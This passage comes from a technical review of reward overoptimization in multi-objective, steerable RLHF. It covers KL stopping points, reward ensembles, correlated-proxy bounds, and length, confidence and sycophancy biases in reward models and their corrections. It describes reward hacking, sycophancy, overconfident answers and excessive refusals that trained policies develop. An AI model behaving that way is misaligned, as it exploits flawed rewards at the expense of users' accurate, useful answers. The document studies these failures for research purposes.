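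Instead of human ratings, they used an evaluation score that averages six text statistics, three for closeness to the human line and three for the diversity of the text. They chose this score so that pushing either reward far enough would eventually lower it, not to model human preferences. A peak is therefore built into the design, and the interesting result is where it lies when both rewards vary.

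To locate it, they first trained policies to maximise one reward alone, without a KL penalty, and plotted the evaluation score against that reward. The score rose and then fell, and they called the reward value at the peak that reward's proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the METEOR, intent and evaluation scores from all these runs. The surface peaked at a different pair of METEOR and intent scores from the two proxy points found separately.

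This is probably because training on one reward also changes the other. In a run that maximises intent, the evaluation score starts to fall at some intent score, but the METEOR score has also changed by then. A policy with the same intent score but a different METEOR score may be well short of its evaluation peak or well past it. A proxy point found by training on one reward alone may therefore not apply to a policy trained on both.

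Further training supported the joint estimate. Policies aimed at the highest point of the surface reached better evaluation scores than policies aimed at the two separate proxy points. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% made the results worse. Lower targets made the evaluation score level off too early, and higher targets pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful.

Still, the surface is weakly supported. All its data come from runs that each trained on a single reward, so its shape between them depends on a flexible polynomial, and none of the runs reached its predicted highest point. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift to the correlation between the rewards, but they studied only one pair and never varied the correlation. The experiment gives good reason to locate proxy points jointly, but it doesn't show how far a given correlation will move them.

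To address this, the researchers replaced fixed weights with targets. In the most successful version, the policy stays as close as possible to the reference policy while each reward reaches its proxy point and goes no further. The algorithm raises a reward's weight when the score is below the target and lowers it when the score is above, making the weight negative if necessary. A version that only required each reward to reach its target did slightly worse, perhaps because the intent score kept climbing past its proxy point. When the researchers trained three times as long as planned, the version with exact targets stayed more stable than ordinary training with fixed weights.

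This remedy removes the control that makes a model steerable. A deployer wants to choose the weights and get a different policy for each choice, but the algorithm sets the weights itself and produces one policy for one pair of targets. Engineers could let deployers choose targets instead, but finding out which pairs of targets are safe would again require gold scores. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the need for some access to the true objective as a weakness of every method it tests.

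*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the same idea to a single learned reward model. Its procedure repeats the unpenalised training several times, compares each run with a gold model and keeps the most conservative proxy point. For a steerable model, that search would take more compute as the number of weightings grew.

### Why one stopping time does not suit every weighting

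A model that accepts any weighting usually comes from a single training run, so all its settings share one stopping time. The RL formula of Gao and colleagues gives an idea of the cost. Suppose it holds at both ends of the weighting range with $\alpha = 1$, and that the harmlessness model is less robust, with $\beta = 0.5$ against 0.3 for helpfulness. These numbers are invented. The gains in gold reward on the objective that has all the weight are then:

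| KL divergence at which training stops | All weight on helpfulness | All weight on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 (peak for harmlessness) | 1.90 | 1.36 |
| 30 | 2.68 | 0.82 |
| 106 (peak for helpfulness) | 3.09 | −1.72 |

Stopping at the harmlessness peak gives up more than a third of the possible gain in helpfulness, while stopping at the helpfulness peak leaves the harmlessness setting worse than the reference policy. A compromise at a KL divergence of 30 gets the helpfulness setting 87% of its best gain and the harmlessness setting 60%. A compromise would lose much less if the two reward models had closer values of $\beta$.

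Using a single KL penalty for all weightings has the same problem. It also lets the model move further from the reference model at some weightings than at others, and these are not necessarily the weightings with the most reliable scores. The safe distance for a mixture of two rewards may fall outside the range between the safe distances for each reward alone, because errors can cancel or accumulate when the scores are combined.

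Even at one fixed weighting, gold harmlessness may start to fall while gold helpfulness is still rising. The deployer's weighted total then peaks somewhere between the peaks of the two scores. Because the total can still be rising while one objective declines, engineers have to track each gold score separately.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes monitoring methods that halt training when a warning indicator appears. Engineers could compute this indicator at several weightings, and could also vary the penalty with the weights. Either way, they would need evidence about where each setting goes wrong, and a good average across settings could hide poor results at one of them.

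### Whether several rewards guard against hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits a reward model's faults to score well without producing good responses. Adding a second reward model may make this harder because a response has to satisfy both, but that depends on whether the models judge the same objective and whether they make the same mistakes.

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same objective. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) tested conservative ensembles, which lower a response's score when the models disagree, for instance by using the lowest score. In the paper's RL experiments, these ensembles always reduced overoptimization and outperformed a single reward model. With a small KL penalty, they prevented overoptimization without any loss of performance.

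*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) later reported a less encouraging result for an ensemble method by Eisenstein and colleagues, which was one of its baselines. In the paper's language-model test, the method improved only slightly on the reference policy's true reward. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the set-ups and ensemble methods differ, but the two together show that an ensemble offers no general guarantee.

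Shared errors are one reason an ensemble can fail. If each of $k$ models has error variance $s^2$ and any two of their errors have correlation $c$, the error variance of their average score is

$$s^2\Big[c + \frac{1-c}{k}\Big]$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 60% of its original value, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. Taking the lowest score instead helps only when at least one model gives the bad response a low score, and models trained on the same comparisons may all have learned the same mistake.

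Engineers can't simply apply conservative scoring across a steerable model's reward models, because these measure different objectives. If they took the lower of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, the weights would have no effect. They could instead build an ensemble for each objective, score each objective conservatively and then apply the weights. But the weights would also scale each ensemble's correction for disagreement, so an objective with a weight of 0.1 would contribute only a tenth of its correction.

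Multi-attribute reward models score several qualities of a response separately. Moskovitz and colleagues mention that this lets engineers measure behaviour in more detail and replace one component without touching the rest. But when the scores are combined in a weighted sum, a high score on one attribute can still make up for a low score on another. If a single network produces all the scores, they may also share its errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

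Image generation offers a direct view of one reward being optimized while others keep watch. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a text-to-image model only on CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its text prompt. They monitored three other rewards, of which ICT also measures the match with the text while HPS and HP predict human preferences. The table gives the changes from the original model, along with how often each reward picked the image that people preferred:

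| Reward | Accuracy on human preferences | After 200 steps | After 300 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.3% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 87.6% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 72.9% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 88.5% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Ba and colleagues interpret the falling preference scores as evidence that the rewards intrinsically conflict. Overoptimizing CLIP would explain the decline equally well, because CLIP is a weak proxy that predicts human choices only slightly better than chance. ICT predicts those choices much better, and its rise suggests that part of the improvement in matching the text is real. The scores alone don't show how much of the decline comes from each cause.

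A second reward protects least against overoptimization when its weight is low. In the last hundred steps, CLIP gained another 0.71 percentage points while HP lost 3.38. A combined score built from these percentage changes would rise if HP's weight were below about 17%. With more weight on HP, the score would fall and training would discourage the change.

Ba and colleagues write that training on several rewards only partly suppresses hacking. They argue that different prompts have different maximum scores, while the usual loss function sets the same target for all of them. But the loss they give subtracts the weighted rewards from a constant target, and a constant doesn't affect the direction of training. The harm must therefore come from training that keeps pushing for higher reward, whatever the weights, on prompts where the model has already reached its best honest score. The remaining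 ways to raise the reward on those prompts may all be exploits.

They also propose two measures that could help compare settings. The joint domination rate is the share of images that beat the baseline on every reward, and the joint collapse rate is the share that do worse on every reward. Large gains by a few images on one exploited reward can raise an average, but they don't count towards joint domination if another reward falls. Ba and colleagues' method, which gives each prompt its own Pareto front as a target, reached a joint domination rate of 48% on two rewards and 17% on four. Human evaluators preferred its images in nearly 80% of comparisons. The method also removes weak reward models during training. Doing this for a steerable model would mean giving up an objective or finding a better reward model for it.

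### Correlated proxies along the weights

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study what a reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses can guarantee after training. They call a proxy $r$-correlated if it has a correlation of $r > 0$ with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, which for a language model is normally the reference policy. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with a policy that has a lower true reward than the base policy. This happens later than the peak in the curves of Gao and colleagues, since a policy past the peak can still be better than the base policy.

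Their guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$. This is the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's for each response, averaged over the new policy's responses, minus one. It weights responses that used to be rare much more heavily than KL does. If a response becomes 100 times as likely, it counts as 99 in the chi-squared average and 4.6 in the KL average.

Let $z$ be the gain in the proxy and $t$ the gain in the true reward, both in standard deviations under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

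$$t \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Big(z - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Liu and colleagues extend this to a worst case. They consider every true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. To find it, split the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The first part rises by $rz$. In the worst case, the remainder falls as far as the change in the policy allows, which gives

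$$t \ \ge\ r z - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - z^2}$$

This bound is tighter, but when the proxy gain is positive, both bounds are above zero exactly when $z^2 > (1-r^2)\chi^2$. They therefore guarantee improvement over the reference for the same policies, though the guaranteed amount can differ.

At every weighting, the relevant correlation is between the combined proxy and the combined true reward. The two examples with length errors from the previous section show how much it can change. For Gaussian scores, $z^2 = 2K$ and $\chi^2 = e^{2K} - 1$, so the condition gives the largest KL divergence at which the bounds still guarantee an improvement. The last column shows where a single KL penalty would take each setting if engineers tuned it to be just safe at the ends:

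| Length errors | Weight on helpfulness | Correlation $r$ | Largest guaranteed KL | KL under a single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 1 or 0 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Opposed | 1/2 | 1 | no limit | 0.16 |
| Shared | 1 or 0 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Shared | 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

With opposed errors, the single penalty restricts the balanced setting most, even though the errors cancel completely in its combined score. With shared errors, the same penalty lets the balanced setting move almost twice as far as the guarantee covers. The guarantee's limits are conservative because they hold for any true reward with the given correlation. In the Gaussian examples, the true weighted reward keeps rising beyond them.

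Checking each reward model against its own objective isn't enough to establish how a weighted mixture of the models correlates with the same mixture of true rewards. Suppose each of two models has a correlation of 0.3 with its own objective and −0.5 with the other one. The two true rewards have a correlation of −0.5 with each other, as do the two proxies, and all four have the same variance. Both models then count as correlated proxies, but at equal weights the combined proxy has a correlation of −0.4 with the combined true reward. Training on it would tend to make the policy worse from the start.

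The correlations could require little computation. Engineers need true or gold ratings on both objectives for one set of responses from the reference policy, and a single table of variances and covariances then gives the correlation at every weighting. Getting ratings reliable enough to treat as true is harder. The guarantee also covers only the weighted total, so a policy can satisfy it and still score below the reference policy on one objective.

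Researchers have chosen these settings by trial and error. Laidlaw and colleagues used a smaller reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37 on the true reward, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the 0.27 spread of the KL results across repeated runs. They also used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which isn't possible in a real deployment.

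Liu and colleagues avoid this by picking the $r$ that gives the best worst-case result. In their language-model test, that was $r = 0.4$. They acknowledge that it is unclear which worst case matters when the real correlation is unknown. Trying five values of $r$ at each of eleven weightings would take 55 training runs. Another version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and guards against the worst weights. The deployer of a steerable model, by contrast, knows the weights but can't be sure of the scores.

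None of the language-model experiments described here reports gold reward along a whole steerable front. Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues, and Laidlaw and colleagues each optimized a single proxy, and Moskovitz and colleagues found their proxy points by optimizing one reward at a time. The claim that the peak moves with the weights is therefore an inference, though a well-supported one. A direct test would need a gold model for each objective, policies trained at several weightings, and measurements of both gold scores at many points during training. If all the peaks fell at nearly the same KL divergence, a single stopping time would suffice for every weighting. If they were far apart, part of any front measured at a single stopping time would come from policies trained for too long or too little.

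## Length and other surface features that reward models share

Researchers have studied length more closely than any other spurious feature. Reward models learn to favour length from the comparisons they are trained on, because annotators pick the longer of two responses slightly more often. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test by Findeis and colleagues (2025), in which a language model labelled pairs of responses by a rule that favours length. Its labels matched 57.1% of the human votes in Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models, and 57.7% of those in PRISM, another preference dataset.

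A reward model that had learned only this rule would score the longer response about 0.29 points higher, the gap at which the Bradley-Terry formula gives 57.1%. With $\beta = 0.1$, training on this small gap multiplies the odds of a long response against an equally good short one by $e^{2.86}$, or about 17. A policy that used to give each of them half the time would then give the long one about 95% of the time.

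Annotators' preference for longer answers is partly justified, because a longer answer can contain more information. But the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't distinguish information from padding. Asking annotators about one objective at a time may not help, because if the same people judge helpfulness and honesty on the same pairs of answers, both reward models can learn to favour length.

Singhal and colleagues published an early measurement in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They also tried to remove the bias by balancing the training data for length. The table gives their results as Lamparth and colleagues summarise them, for three preference datasets:

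| Dataset | Correlation of reward with length | After balancing | Change in reward model accuracy | Wins against the policy trained without balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | −8.9 points | not reported |
| Stack | 0.55 | −0.09 | −8.1 points | 57% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | −6.9 points | 44% |

Balancing lowered accuracy on WebGPT from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Either the original reward model had learned little besides length, or balancing removed useful information along with the bias. The size of the loss is uncertain, because accuracy fell by only 3.2 points when Bu and colleagues (2025) applied the same correction to the same dataset. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation, and the resulting policy was worse.

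### What persists in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for several biases. Four of them, three from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI, perform near the top of a standard leaderboard. The fifth is an older model built on the DeBERTa network.

To test for length bias, the researchers had a language model solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each problem they kept a correct solution, an incorrect one, and a version of the correct one padded from an average of 171 words to 477. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether or not it was padded. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct solution was short, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and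 were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the right one was long. Their developers apparently overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for length.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the responses. Skywork-Llama-8B is one of the models that penalise padding in mathematics, but on RewardBench2, a broader test set, its scores tend to rise with length (correlation 0.27). A correction tuned on one kind of prompt could therefore make the bias worse on another.

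Features other than length also still raise scores. The next table combines the sycophancy and confidence tests by Fein and colleagues with length correlations from Lamparth and colleagues, who used AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. They computed the correlation among 64 responses to each prompt, then averaged over the prompts.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Agrees with a user's wrong answer | Agrees with a user's right answer | Correlation of preferred confidence with correctness |
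|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 63% | 60% | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | 43% | 84% | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | 24% | 96% | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 31% | 89% | 0.35 |
| Allen-Llama-8B | −0.06 | 58% | 99.6% | 0.27 |

The two middle columns measure sycophancy, the tendency to favour agreement with the user. They include only questions that the reward model got right when the user suggested no answer. Even the best model scored the user's wrong answer higher about a quarter of the time. Allen-Llama-8B is the only model here that scores longer responses lower on average, yet it is almost as sycophantic as DeBERTa, so weak length bias doesn't show that a reward model is free of other biases.

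For the last column, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which version scored highest. A good reward model would favour high confidence only when the answer was right. They also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, which lowered the models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones by 22.6% on average. All five models preferred a wrong answer without this phrase to the same wrong answer with it.

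The scores also varied with writing style. For each response, the researchers measured how much more typical it was of one language model than of nine others. This measure's correlation with reward averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, accounting for 4 to 16% of the variance in reward ranks. The order of answer options also mattered, with deviations of 2% to 28% across positions.

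Most of these tests use questions with known answers, and the five models score overall quality instead of a single objective. The tests don't show how strongly a given helpfulness or harmlessness model has each bias.

### Three patterns along a front

The effect of a length bias on a steerable model depends on whether each reward model favors longer or shorter responses. Suppose an extra hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) add 0.6 points to the helpfulness score and 0.2 to the harmlessness score, regardless of content. The bonus in the combined score then lies between 0.2 and 0.6 at every weighting, so training lengthens responses at every setting. A deployer who compares the settings with one another may see only modest differences in length. They can detect the problem only by comparing the model with the reference policy, and no choice of weights can correct it.

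If the harmlessness model subtracts 0.2 points instead, the length bonus with weight $w$ on helpfulness is $0.8w - 0.2$, which is positive when $w$ is above one quarter and negative below that. A deployer who asks for more harmlessness therefore also gets shorter answers. The Gaussian example with opposed length errors showed how this can look like a severe conflict of objectives. The opposite signs in the table of reward models make this pattern plausible, as does any reward for refusals, which are often short.

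Wu and colleagues (2023) may have observed the effect of a shared length bias when they trained a model on separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. Raising the weight on relevance shortened the outputs, and the factuality and completeness scores fell. They concluded that the objectives compete. Lamparth and colleagues object that these scores came from the reward models used in training and so don't show how true quality changed. Part of the fall in completeness is probably real, because a shorter answer tends to cover less, but factuality has no such obvious link to length.

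Length can also be an objective in its own right. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to summarise posts from the website Reddit. One reward was the score $r$ of a reward model trained on human preferences, and the other was the negative number of tokens, so the combined reward was

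$$r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

Varying $\alpha$ traced a front between the preference score and brevity. The table shows some of the trained policies, together with ratings by another language model:

| Policy | Preference score | Tokens | Rated success | Rated verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.45 | 115 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Preference score only | 5.64 | 95 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| With length penalty, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 4.68 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
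| Trained to match demonstrations | 4.23 | 39 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Demonstrations (summaries annotators chose) | 4.14 | 40 | 0.94 | 0.41 |

Token counts are exact, so any measurement error on this front is in the preference score. Between the second and third rows, the summaries became 45 tokens shorter and lost almost a point of preference score, but their rated success stayed at 0.99. The reward model may have penalised the loss of text that readers wouldn't miss. However, a success rating so close to its maximum can't show small differences. Training on the preference score alone had also already shortened the summaries from 115 to 95 tokens, so this reward model evidently doesn't always favour length.

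The nominal weight also predicts the trade-off poorly. At $\alpha = 0.005$, saving 45 tokens adds only 0.225 points to the combined reward, but the policy lost 0.96 points in exchange. By the formula, the policy trained without a length penalty has the higher combined reward, 5.16 against 4.43. Training therefore didn't find the best policy for the stated weights, unless it rescaled the rewards in a way the formula omits.

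Rita and colleagues use demonstrations to choose a point on the front. For each prompt and each reward, their method minimises the squared difference between the policy's score and the demonstration's score. Exceeding the demonstration's score on either reward increases that difference, so the method limits overoptimization and removes the need to tune $\alpha$. Someone who wants a different balance has to collect different demonstrations, and the policy will reproduce whatever biases affect the demonstrations' scores.

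### Corrections for length

Engineers can also try to remove length from the reward before training. ArmoRM (2024), a reward model with several objectives, subtracts a predicted verbosity rating from each objective's score:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

ArmoRM's designers choose $\lambda_i$ so that each objective's corrected score has no rank correlation with the verbosity rating on a dataset of responses. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the final score can still depend on verbosity, although correcting each objective before combining them looks well suited to steering. If every corrected score had zero covariance with verbosity, so would any fixed weighted sum of them. Zero rank correlation doesn't guarantee this, and ArmoRM also varies its weights from prompt to prompt. Its designers tested it as a judge of existing responses and didn't train a policy on it.

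Even when the true correlation between length and score is zero over a whole dataset, scores can still be biased by length within each prompt. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 tokens that score 1 and 0, and another has responses of 300 and 400 tokens that score 1.5 and 0.5. The correlation over all four responses is zero, but the shorter response to each prompt scores one point higher, and training compares responses to the same prompt.

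Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a curve that predicts the score from length, then subtract the prediction from the score. Lamparth and colleagues applied this correction to the five reward models and found that it reduced the average size of the overall correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04, but slightly increased the average size within prompts. They compared it with a correction by Fein and colleagues, which averages the reward model's internal activations for padded answers and for concise ones and takes the difference as a "length direction". The correction then removes the component along that direction from every response's activations before the response is scored.

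| Correction | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K | Accuracy of chosen GSM8K answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 | 62.1% |
| Subtract the fitted curve | 0.12 | 0.10 | 61.2% |
| Remove the length direction | 0.04 | 0.01 | 62.8% |

These correlations are averages over five reward models, ignoring sign. Removing the length direction worked better overall, but on AlpacaEval it worsened the responses chosen by Allen-Llama-8B, which already slightly favoured short responses. The same technique didn't solve sycophancy in tests by Fein and colleagues. Removing a direction for agreement reduced agreement with users who were wrong, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right or caused other losses.

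ODIN (2024) separates length from quality during reward model training. Its reward model has two output layers, or heads, one for length and one for quality. Training encourages the length head's score to correlate with response length and discourages that correlation in the quality head's score. Engineers discard the length head before they train the policy. The quality head's correlation with length was close to zero, and policies trained on it outscored those trained on an ordinary reward model at equal response lengths.

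Later tests by other groups were less favourable. Bu and colleagues found that a judge preferred the ODIN policy in 28% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 31%, though the ODIN responses were also about a fifth shorter. They did better by keeping the length head and learning from each prompt how much weight to give it. This policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, again with shorter responses. Kim and colleagues (2026) also got a poor result with ODIN, but their policy ended training worse than it started, so the run may simply have failed.

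Other methods adjust for length during policy training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a response. This logarithm is a sum over tokens, so if each token contributes 0.02, a response of 100 tokens gets an implicit reward of $2\beta$ and one of 300 tokens gets $6\beta$, even though its tokens are no better. SimPO (2024) drops the old probabilities and divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. C2PO (2026) also rescales its implicit reward by length and reports higher accuracy on bias benchmarks with general ability preserved. Those tests measure how well the model classifies given answers. They don't measure which features become more common in the answers it writes.

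Adding a length penalty to DPO has had mixed results. In experiments by Park and colleagues (2024), the penalty shortened responses, but at the weakest KL setting the policy's win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to 45%. Length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in the implicit reward in 11 of 12 penalised settings.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

A correction can remove one bias and strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and demonstrate it with a simple length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B. Their algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt, here four, and makes those that score above the group average more likely. The reward was

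$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. They used penalty coefficients of 0, 4 and 8 and trained four policies with each, using different random seeds. At a coefficient of 8, a response that is 34 tokens shorter gains 2.7 points.

They then tested each policy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. For TriviaQA, each policy also had to output a probability that its answer was right.

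| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended. At a coefficient of 8, however, the model answered far fewer TriviaQA questions correctly, stated more confidence and was worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. MMLU scores alone would not have shown these changes. At a coefficient of 4, the changes were in the same direction but too small to be clear with four seeds. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at about their original levels, so reward training alone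 doesn't explain the damage.

Lamparth and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of how length penalties and reward models together favour short, confident answers. A hedge such as "I may be wrong about the year" takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it. Reward models also tend to score hedged answers lower, and in other research they scored the same response higher when it came with a statement of greater confidence.

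This explains the rise in confidence better than the drop in accuracy. The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, from 24 without the penalty to 43 at the highest coefficient. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those points and higher confidence for only 4, and using fewer hedges doesn't necessarily make an answer wrong. The researchers didn't test directly whether the reward model favoured confidence in these responses, and they didn't count refusals. Results also varied considerably across the four seeds, with a 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy from 29% to 52%. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can harm behaviour other than length, and weaker evidence that the harm came from the reward model favouring confidence.

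Sycophancy didn't clearly change. At the three coefficients, the model abandoned 58%, 65% and 60% of its right answers when a user questioned them. There was reason to expect a change, because a length penalty could favour responses that endorse a person's behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjustment for the model and the prompt, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, the same models' separate yes-or-no verdicts showed no reliable link with length.

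The penalty coefficient works much like a steering weight. This is an inference, since the experiment trained separate policies and no steerable model. With $\ell = n/100$, the reward can be written as

$$r - \lambda \ell = (1+\lambda)\left[\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,r + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,(-\ell)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is a weighted sum of the preference score and brevity, with weights that sum to one. Coefficients of 0, 4 and 8 put weights of 0, 0.8 and 0.89 on brevity. These weights depend on the unit of length. If engineers counted single tokens instead of hundreds, the same reward would put a weight of 0.07 on brevity at the highest coefficient. The factor $1+\lambda$ also matters, because scaling up the reward at a fixed KL penalty lets the best policy move further from the reference.

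If the analogy holds, a deployer who gives more weight to brevity could get a less accurate and more overconfident model without seeing this on a chart of preference score against length. The same could happen even if nobody has made length an objective. In the example with opposite length biases, moving all the weight from helpfulness to harmlessness changes the combined length bonus from 0.6 to −0.2 points per hundred tokens. This has the same effect on length as adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.8, a tenth of the highest value in the experiment.

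### Why a fixed test set cannot detect substitution

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can reliably distinguish a removed bias from one that has moved, even if the developer knows the true reward of every response in it. This is because training depends on how features occur together in the policy's own responses, and the test set may contain a different mixture.

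The proof uses three Gaussian features: length $L$, confidence $C$ and quality $Q$. Quality is the true reward, and the reward model's score is $L + C + Q$. In the test set, the features are independent, so subtracting the score's dependence on length leaves exactly $C + Q$. Every test then shows that the length bias is gone and the dependence on confidence and quality is unchanged.

Now train policies on the original and the corrected scores. By the covariance formula for Gaussian scores, removing $L$ changes the average of any feature $g$ by

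$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g, L)}{\beta}$$

where the covariance is over the reference policy's responses. Four reference policies with different covariances give four different outcomes, here with unit variances and $\beta = 1$:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
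| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but confidence bias grows |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in all four rows, so any score computed from them is the same too. Adding more test questions about confidence or sycophancy wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the policy. The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence in the middle two rows, which makes confidence fall. This still counts as substitution, because the proof's definition includes any change in another spurious feature. Reversing the sign makes confidence rise, as it did in the GRPO experiment, and the argument works the same way.

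The proof depends on the test set differing from the reference policy's responses. If developers test on samples from that policy and know $\beta$, they can weight each sample in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$ and estimate how training would change every feature. For a steerable model, they could reuse the same samples for each weighting of the rewards by replacing $r$ with the combined score. The estimate becomes unreliable when training makes very rare responses common, because the sample contains few or none of them.

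A second theorem gives a sufficient test for whether a correction succeeded. Developers train one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then compare the true reward and every other spurious feature in the two policies' responses. The correction succeeded if true reward rises and none of the other features changes. This follows almost directly from how Lamparth and colleagues define success. The test is still hard to use in practice because someone must know the true reward and list the spurious features in advance. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test shows only that the bias didn't move to any listed feature.

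They recommend a version that needs less compute. It uses best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two reference policies, and tracks length, confidence and sycophancy. They also want developers to report how a correction changes the spread of the scores, because a narrower spread effectively strengthens the KL penalty even if every ranking stays the same. In a steerable model, a narrower spread would also reduce the corrected objective's influence at a given weight.

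### Evidence from published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference training. No method had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting it to another feature or damaging true quality. For five methods, a measure of true reward fell in at least one setting. Studies of another 12 reported better policies but didn't track enough other features, and studies of the remaining 13 didn't isolate or measure the correction's effect on a trained policy's quality. No study in the review measured confidence in the trained policy's responses.

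Missing evidence doesn't mean that a method failed. For two of the five methods with a measured decline, the decline comes from new tests by Lamparth and colleagues. One of them, the length-direction method, improved AlpacaEval results for four of the five reward models. The declines in those tests were small. On AlpacaEval, the fitted-curve correction won 48.7% and 48.2% of comparisons with the uncorrected version in the two cases where it did worse. The measure adjusts for length imperfectly, so a change in length alone could have contributed to such results.

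One earlier result resembles the GRPO experiment. Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three other language models with a similar length penalty and a different reward model. The policies' win rates still declined late in training, which Miao and colleagues attribute to excessive refusals. They didn't compare the refusal rate with that of a policy trained without the penalty, so their experiment can't show that the penalty caused the refusals.

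### When length carries real quality

Some of the correlation between reward and length is justified. A legal comparison of three contracts needs a longer answer than a question about a capital city, and a reward model that ignored length would have to recognise the extra content in some other way. Hu and colleagues (2025) separated the amount of information in a response from its length and found that part of the correlation with reward reflects real content. Bu and colleagues tested two methods for reducing length bias, data balancing and ODIN, and found that both more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

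Longer answers can also be better in some ways and worse in others. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained a model on written grading criteria, most of which credited a response for including something. Responses grew longer, and independent judges rated them about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality. The result comes from one training run and doesn't prove that length caused either change.

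Lamparth and colleagues propose a way to diagnose why a length correction has reduced true quality. Engineers train several policies, each with a different fraction of the estimated bias subtracted from the reward. If some fraction gives a better policy than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If every fraction makes the policy worse, length was carrying information that the rest of the score didn't capture, and a weaker correction won't recover it. In a steerable model, the best fraction may differ between objectives, since detail that makes an answer more helpful may not make it more harmless.

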